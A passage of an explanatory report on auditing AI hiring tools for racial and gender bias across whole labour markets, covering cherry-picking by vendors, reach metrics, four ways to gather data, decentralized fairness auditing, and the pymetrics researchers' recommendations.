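This worst case assumes that the company knows which decisions the auditor checked and can build a model flexible enough to change almost any of the others. Records of real applicants make cheating harder because they show what the tool actually did. No one has shown that a hiring vendor has cheated this way.

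Choosing favourable data would be much easier. A vendor may be able to justify several time periods or combinations of employers. Gerchick and colleagues report that the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed worried that New York's loose rules leave room for cherry-picking. If a tool has a 30% chance of passing on each of five independent data sets, a vendor that tries all five has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass to publish.

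Regulators could prevent some of this by fixing the time period in advance and requiring results for every position with enough applicants. Facchini also proposes that every response from a language model identify the version that produced it. An auditor could then check whether the model that passed is the one screening applicants.

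## How a whole-market audit would work

Nobody has published a market audit of hiring tools, which would measure what applicants meet across all the vendors in a labour market. The pymetrics study comes closest, since it followed people across 156 employers, but those employers all used the same vendor. A full market audit would need to establish which models are biased against which groups, how many applications each group sends to each model, and which models each person meets.

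### The data behind each output

Bommasani and colleagues store their data in grids with a row for each applicant. For a market audit, each column would be a position, labelled with its model and vendor, because one model can be biased at one position and not at another. Let $C_{ij}$ be the number of applications that person $i$ sent to position $j$, and let $b_j$ be 1 if that position is biased against the person's group and 0 if not. The person's number of biased encounters is then:

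$$N_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,b_j$$

The application share, $q$, is the sum of $N_i$ over everyone in the group, divided by the group's total applications. Reach is the share of people whose $N_i$ is at least 1, and repeated exposure is the share whose $N_i$ is at least some higher number, such as 5.

| Output | Data needed | Are group totals enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of biased models ($p$) | Each group's applications and selection rate at every position | Yes |
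| Application share ($q$) | The same | Yes |
| Reach | Also which positions each person applied to | No |
| Repeated exposure | The same as for reach, with repeat applications counted | No |
| Rejection everywhere | Which positions each person applied to, and every result | No |

Vendors could therefore publish $p$ and $q$ without releasing anyone's personal record. To measure the rate at which applicants are rejected everywhere, an auditor needs individual records but no bias tests or information about race. To judge whether that rate is high, the auditor also needs each position's overall rejection rate. Toups and colleagues designed their original grid to record errors, which requires knowing the right answer for each person. Nobody knows the right answer for job applicants, so the pymetrics grid records rejections, whether or not they were mistakes.

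If few models are biased, an auditor can estimate reach from the number of people each model screens and the number each pair of models has in common. Suppose 1,000 members of a group are looking for work. One biased model screens 300 of them, another screens 200, and 60 people meet both. Reach is (300 + 200 − 60) / 1,000 = 44%. Suppose a third biased model screens 100 people, of whom 30 also meet the first model and 20 also meet the second. The number reached is then 600 − 110 = 490, plus the number who meet all three, which is at most 20, so reach is between 49% and 51%. With hundreds of biased models and many applications per person, the range would usually be too wide to be useful.

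An audit based only on vendors' records would also miss people who apply only to employers without screening tools, so it would overstate the share of all job seekers who meet a biased model.

### Which vendor to repair first

Suppose two of ten vendors sell only models biased against a group, and the other eight sell no such models. One of the biased vendors handles 30% of the group's applications and the other handles 2%. Each applicant sends five applications, and each application goes to a vendor independently of the others.

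| | Biased vendors | $q$ | Average biased encounters | Reach | Met two or more times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 20% | 32% | 1.6 | 85% | 51% |
| Large vendor repaired | 10% | 2% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Small vendor repaired | 10% | 30% | 1.5 | 83% | 47% |

Repairing the large vendor's model cuts the share of applicants who meet a biased model from 85% to 10%, while repairing the small vendor's cuts it only to 83%. An auditor who only counted biased vendors would miss this difference, because either repair halves their share.

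Repairing the small vendor's model seems to achieve little here because most people who meet that vendor also meet the large one. If the large vendor has already been repaired, repairing the small one lowers reach by ten points, from 10% to zero, instead of by two. The change in reach is a poor way to compare repairs because it depends on their order. In contrast, the large vendor accounts for 1.5 of the 1.6 average encounters and the small one for 0.1, whichever the auditor repairs first.

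The priority is the same even if applications are not independent. If each person's five applications all went through one vendor, reach would start at 32% and fall to 2% after the large repair or to 30% after the small one.

An auditor should also consider how severe the bias is. Suppose the large vendor's models recommend the group 15 percentage points less often than the top group, and the small vendor's models 40 points less often. Out of every 100 applications from the group, the group loses 4.5 recommendations because of the large vendor's models and 0.8 because of the small vendor's. The small vendor's gap would have to be 15 times as wide as the large vendor's to cause the same loss.

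Adverse impact was similarly concentrated among Pymetrics positions. About 19 of the 82 biased ones probably accounted for 80% of the adverse impact against Black applicants. This estimate treats the published figure of 23.3% of positions as a share of the biased ones, but Bommasani and colleagues do not specify which positions they used. If they measured adverse impact by counting applications sent to biased positions, the 23.3% can't be a share of all 772 tested positions, because the 82 biased ones are only 10.6% of that total and received all the applications counted.

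The fit is not exact, because 19 out of 82 is 23.2%. The researchers may instead have counted lost recommendations at every tested position with any gap. The base could then be all 772 positions, and the 80% would be spread over about 180 of them. This is less likely, since elsewhere they count adverse impact only at positions that fail the test. But under this reading, the repair list would be nearly ten times as long, so a market audit should publish the ranked list itself.

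### Four ways to get the data

No one has published a full costing for any of these methods, so the amounts below are rough illustrations.

#### Linked records from vendors

Linked records could supply every output in the table. Pymetrics gave each applicant a single ID across all its clients, but different vendors have no common ID, so an auditor would have to match people by a detail such as their email address. Matching errors can badly distort the results. If everyone sends ten applications and $q$ is 10%, reach is 65%. If the auditor mistakes each person for two people with five applications each, the estimated reach is 41%.

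An auditor covering ten vendors would need ten agreements, and the legal work alone could be expensive. The agreement between pymetrics and the researchers' university required the university to encrypt the data, log everyone's access and cover any losses to the company from claims over the data's use. It also allowed the company to start fixing any problems the researchers found and to have those efforts described in the publication.

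Employers may have to consent as well. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) that a vendor handling personal data only on an employer's behalf must not share it without the employer's permission. A vendor with 156 clients, as many as pymetrics, could need permission from each of them.

A linked file would create a serious privacy problem because it would list every job a person had applied for, including those their current employer didn't know about. Removing names would only partly protect applicants, since a combination of employers and dates may fit just one person.

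A whole-market audit would mainly miss vendors that refuse to take part and applicants whose race is unknown, who made up about 60% of people in the pymetrics data. The ICO found that some vendors guessed race from names, often without a lawful basis, and that the guesses were not accurate enough to monitor bias.

#### A fixed panel of test applicants

An auditor could instead have every model score the same applicants. Bommasani and colleagues did this with 495 models from one vendor to simulate repeated rejection. The models scored 939 past applicants and produced about 465,000 recommendations.

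Because every model judges the same people, any differences in the results come from the models. A panel also works for jobs with few applicants. With 500 Black and 500 White members, it would detect a true impact ratio of 0.75 about 85% of the time at the selection rates used earlier. The pymetrics sample was not designed for this, and a random draw of 939 people would include only about 34 who had stated that they were Black.

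The simulation was probably cheap because pymetrics had already stored everyone's game results. A panel testing several vendors would have to play games, record video interviews and fill in questionnaires. If each of ten vendors' assessments took half an hour, 1,000 people would need 5,000 hours. Paying them $20 an hour would cost $100,000, not including staff time.

An audit would need to run some tools more than once per person, because a single run would mix bias with chance. In early 2026 Privacy International set up ten identical job listings on each of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and applied to each listing with the same CV under a different test name. The scores varied on both platforms, and on Talenteria they varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection.

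A panel makes privacy easier to protect than linked records do, because its members can give consent and a résumé screener can be tested with fictitious people. Its main limitation is that it cannot show where real people apply, so it gives $p$ but neither $q$ nor reach. The panel may also differ from a job's actual applicants. The pymetrics models passed a similar test before release, and some still showed adverse impact in use. A vendor that recognised the panel could treat its members differently from other applicants.

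#### Surveys and donated records

An auditor could survey people about where they had applied, then find out which tools those employers used. This is probably the cheapest method, because measuring a reach of about 50% to within three percentage points would take a random sample of only roughly 1,070 people from each group. The privacy risk is fairly small if the auditor stores the answers without names.

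Its weakness is that applicants often do not know what screened them. The ICO spoke with more than 30 employers, all of whom took part voluntarily, between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers are probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement and need to inform candidates better. An employer's list of vendors would only partly fill this gap, because the employer may use a tool for only some positions.

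Applicants could also donate their confirmation emails, assessment links and rejection letters. These would be more reliable than memory and could cover every vendor, though someone would have to sort them. No known study has measured exposure to biased hiring models this way. Donors would consent, but each donation would still reveal a whole job search and the names of recruiters. People who were angry about being rejected might also be more willing to donate. Like a survey, donated records would show only which tools people met, so a separate test would have to establish which were biased.

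#### Regulators' powers

Regulators can sometimes demand data that researchers have to request. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited several vendors, reviewing the same ten areas at each, and made 296 recommendations. The ICO says the vendors fully accepted 97% of these and partly accepted the rest. But the vendors had agreed to take part, and the audits assessed compliance with data protection law, not how many applicants met a biased tool.

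In the United States, the EEOC collects annual reports on workforce demographics from companies with at least 100 employees. An audit could not use these reports to measure reach, because they contain anonymous employee totals rather than applicant records. The agency voted in 2026 to publish a proposal to end the reports, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*.

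Existing powers also work only if the government is willing to use them. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the EEOC began applying existing law to employment technology while she chaired it, and that the Trump administration is now attacking the protection against disparate impact. A regulator whose priorities change with each government is a poor basis for an audit that needs to run every year.

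Taxpayers and vendors would share the cost of a compulsory audit, and some people would reasonably object to a government file of everyone's job applications. US agencies can investigate discrimination based on characteristics such as race, age and sex, but people whom every model rejects may have none of these in common, so the law may not cover them.

### New methods from 2026

Employers could audit a shared model without giving anyone their applicants' records. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, describe a system in which many auditors test one language model, each with its own private data. Auditor $i$ shares only four numbers: how many people it tested from each of two groups ($A_i$ and $B_i$) and how many of them got a positive decision ($a_i$ and $b_i$). Everyone then calculates the gap from the totals for all $n$ auditors:

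$$\text{gap} = \frac{a_1 + \dots + a_n}{A_1 + \dots + A_n} - \frac{b_1 + \dots + b_n}{B_1 + \dots + B_n}$$

Adding up the auditors' counts works much better than averaging their separate estimates. In a test on online comments about Christians and Muslims, 20 auditors had very different data, and the middle 90% of their estimates covered a range of 1.81 out of a possible 2.

The audit is vulnerable to auditors who lie. Two dishonest auditors among 22 were enough to make a model with a true gap of −0.23 look fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore run the audit in rounds, limit how much each auditor can contribute per round, and give less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. With this defence, no very unfair or moderately unfair model passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest.

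The one change a hiring audit would need is for employers to report separate counts for each position, because adding up counts from different jobs can hide opposite disparities, as in the earlier example of finance and warehouse jobs. These counts would give $p$ and $q$ but not reach, because no one could tell from them whether the same person applied to two employers.

An end-to-end audit follows people through every stage of one hiring process. *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, covers seven stages and about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, not a significant difference. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. The ratio was 0.76 for full-time jobs and slightly above 1 for part-time ones.

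Missing records can make a selection rate impossible to calculate. In this audit, agency staff searched for candidates on a vendor's platform, which returned only matching profiles and kept no record of the rest, so the number of people excluded at that stage is unknown. The vendor did not disclose its matching rules to the agency or the auditor.

The gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates also halved, but that alone would have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points. *Applied and Filtered* therefore recommends continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits. The EU's AI Act will require vendors to do this monitoring, though employers hold much of the data they need. The Act's deadline for high-risk systems is now December 2, 2027.

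### What the pymetrics researchers recommend

Bommasani and colleagues make four recommendations. The first, as noted earlier, is to measure adverse impact at each position.

The second is for agencies to strengthen market surveillance, for example by using their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, since one vendor may hold the same person's results from many employers. Counting vendors is not enough, because models from different companies can reject the same people. If privacy concerns prevent even anonymous linking of records, the researchers suggest monitoring unemployment and the length of job searches instead. That would be a weak substitute, since searches get longer for many reasons unrelated to screening tools.

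Third, agencies should monitor how common algorithmic monoculture is. The researchers worry about bias and repeated rejection, but also that an outage at one large vendor could delay hiring at thousands of employers, and that rivals using the same vendor may compete less for workers.

The fourth recommendation is that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. The model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires this of online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. A hiring law would need a much lower threshold, because pymetrics assessed only about 3.4 million people worldwide in four years.

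The case for compulsory access is strong because the study may discourage vendors from volunteering their data. Pymetrics shared its data and got worldwide headlines about racial disparities, while vendors that shared nothing avoided that scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that companies may now be less willing to share data or even to ask applicants about race. A law on access alone would not solve the problem of vendors not asking about race, since they would have no data on it to hand over.

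### Objections to market audits

A market reach of 85% does not show which company broke a rule, and perhaps none did, since a model can show adverse impact and still be lawful. Like the unemployment rate, the figure can still help decide where help is needed. The data behind a market audit can also show how much each position contributes, which helps set priorities but does not assign blame. The large vendor in the repair example has more customers than the small one, but it is no more at fault for each application.

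Ranking by volume can neglect people who apply for uncommon jobs. Suppose the small vendor screens only for one trade, and its 2% of applications come from people who apply nowhere else. Repairing the large vendor would not help them, and they would still meet a biased model all five times. An auditor should therefore report reach by occupation and reserve some effort for small positions. With time for 30 detailed inspections, the auditor could inspect the 20 busiest biased positions and ten drawn at random from the rest. The random inspections would also give a rough idea of how common bias is where few people apply.

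The privacy objection is strongest against a permanent file of everyone's applications, which a market audit does not need. Group totals are enough to calculate $p$ and $q$. To measure reach, the auditor could link the records of a random sample of people who agree to it. Vendors could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that can count the people who appear on both of two lists without revealing either list. Some privacy risk would remain, and people who decline to join the sample may differ from those who agree.

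Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a single shared algorithm might make discrimination easier to detect and eliminate. If every employer used the same algorithm, its ranking would directly determine who was hired. With many algorithms, the outcome also depends on how they interact and which firm hires first. They also suggest combining many algorithms into one that averages their scores, which would keep some of the benefits of variety, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

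One algorithm is easier to inspect than a hundred, but an auditor would still need data from every position, because the same model can be biased for some positions and not others. A mistake would also affect more applicants. If a test misses a biased model 15% of the time and every employer uses that model, there is a 15% chance that the whole market stays exposed. If employers used ten separate models, a single miss would affect only people applying to employers that use the missed model.

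Market audits and vendor audits can also be combined. Every vendor would publish each group's applications and selection rates by position, in a common format. The market auditor would rank the positions by lost recommendations, and vendor auditors would investigate the positions at the top of the list and those in the random sample to find the cause. After a repair, they would test the model again on new applicants. Once a year, the market auditor would link the records of a sample of applicants to see whether reach had fallen along with $q$. If $q$ had fallen but reach had not, many of the people the repairs helped would still be meeting another biased model.
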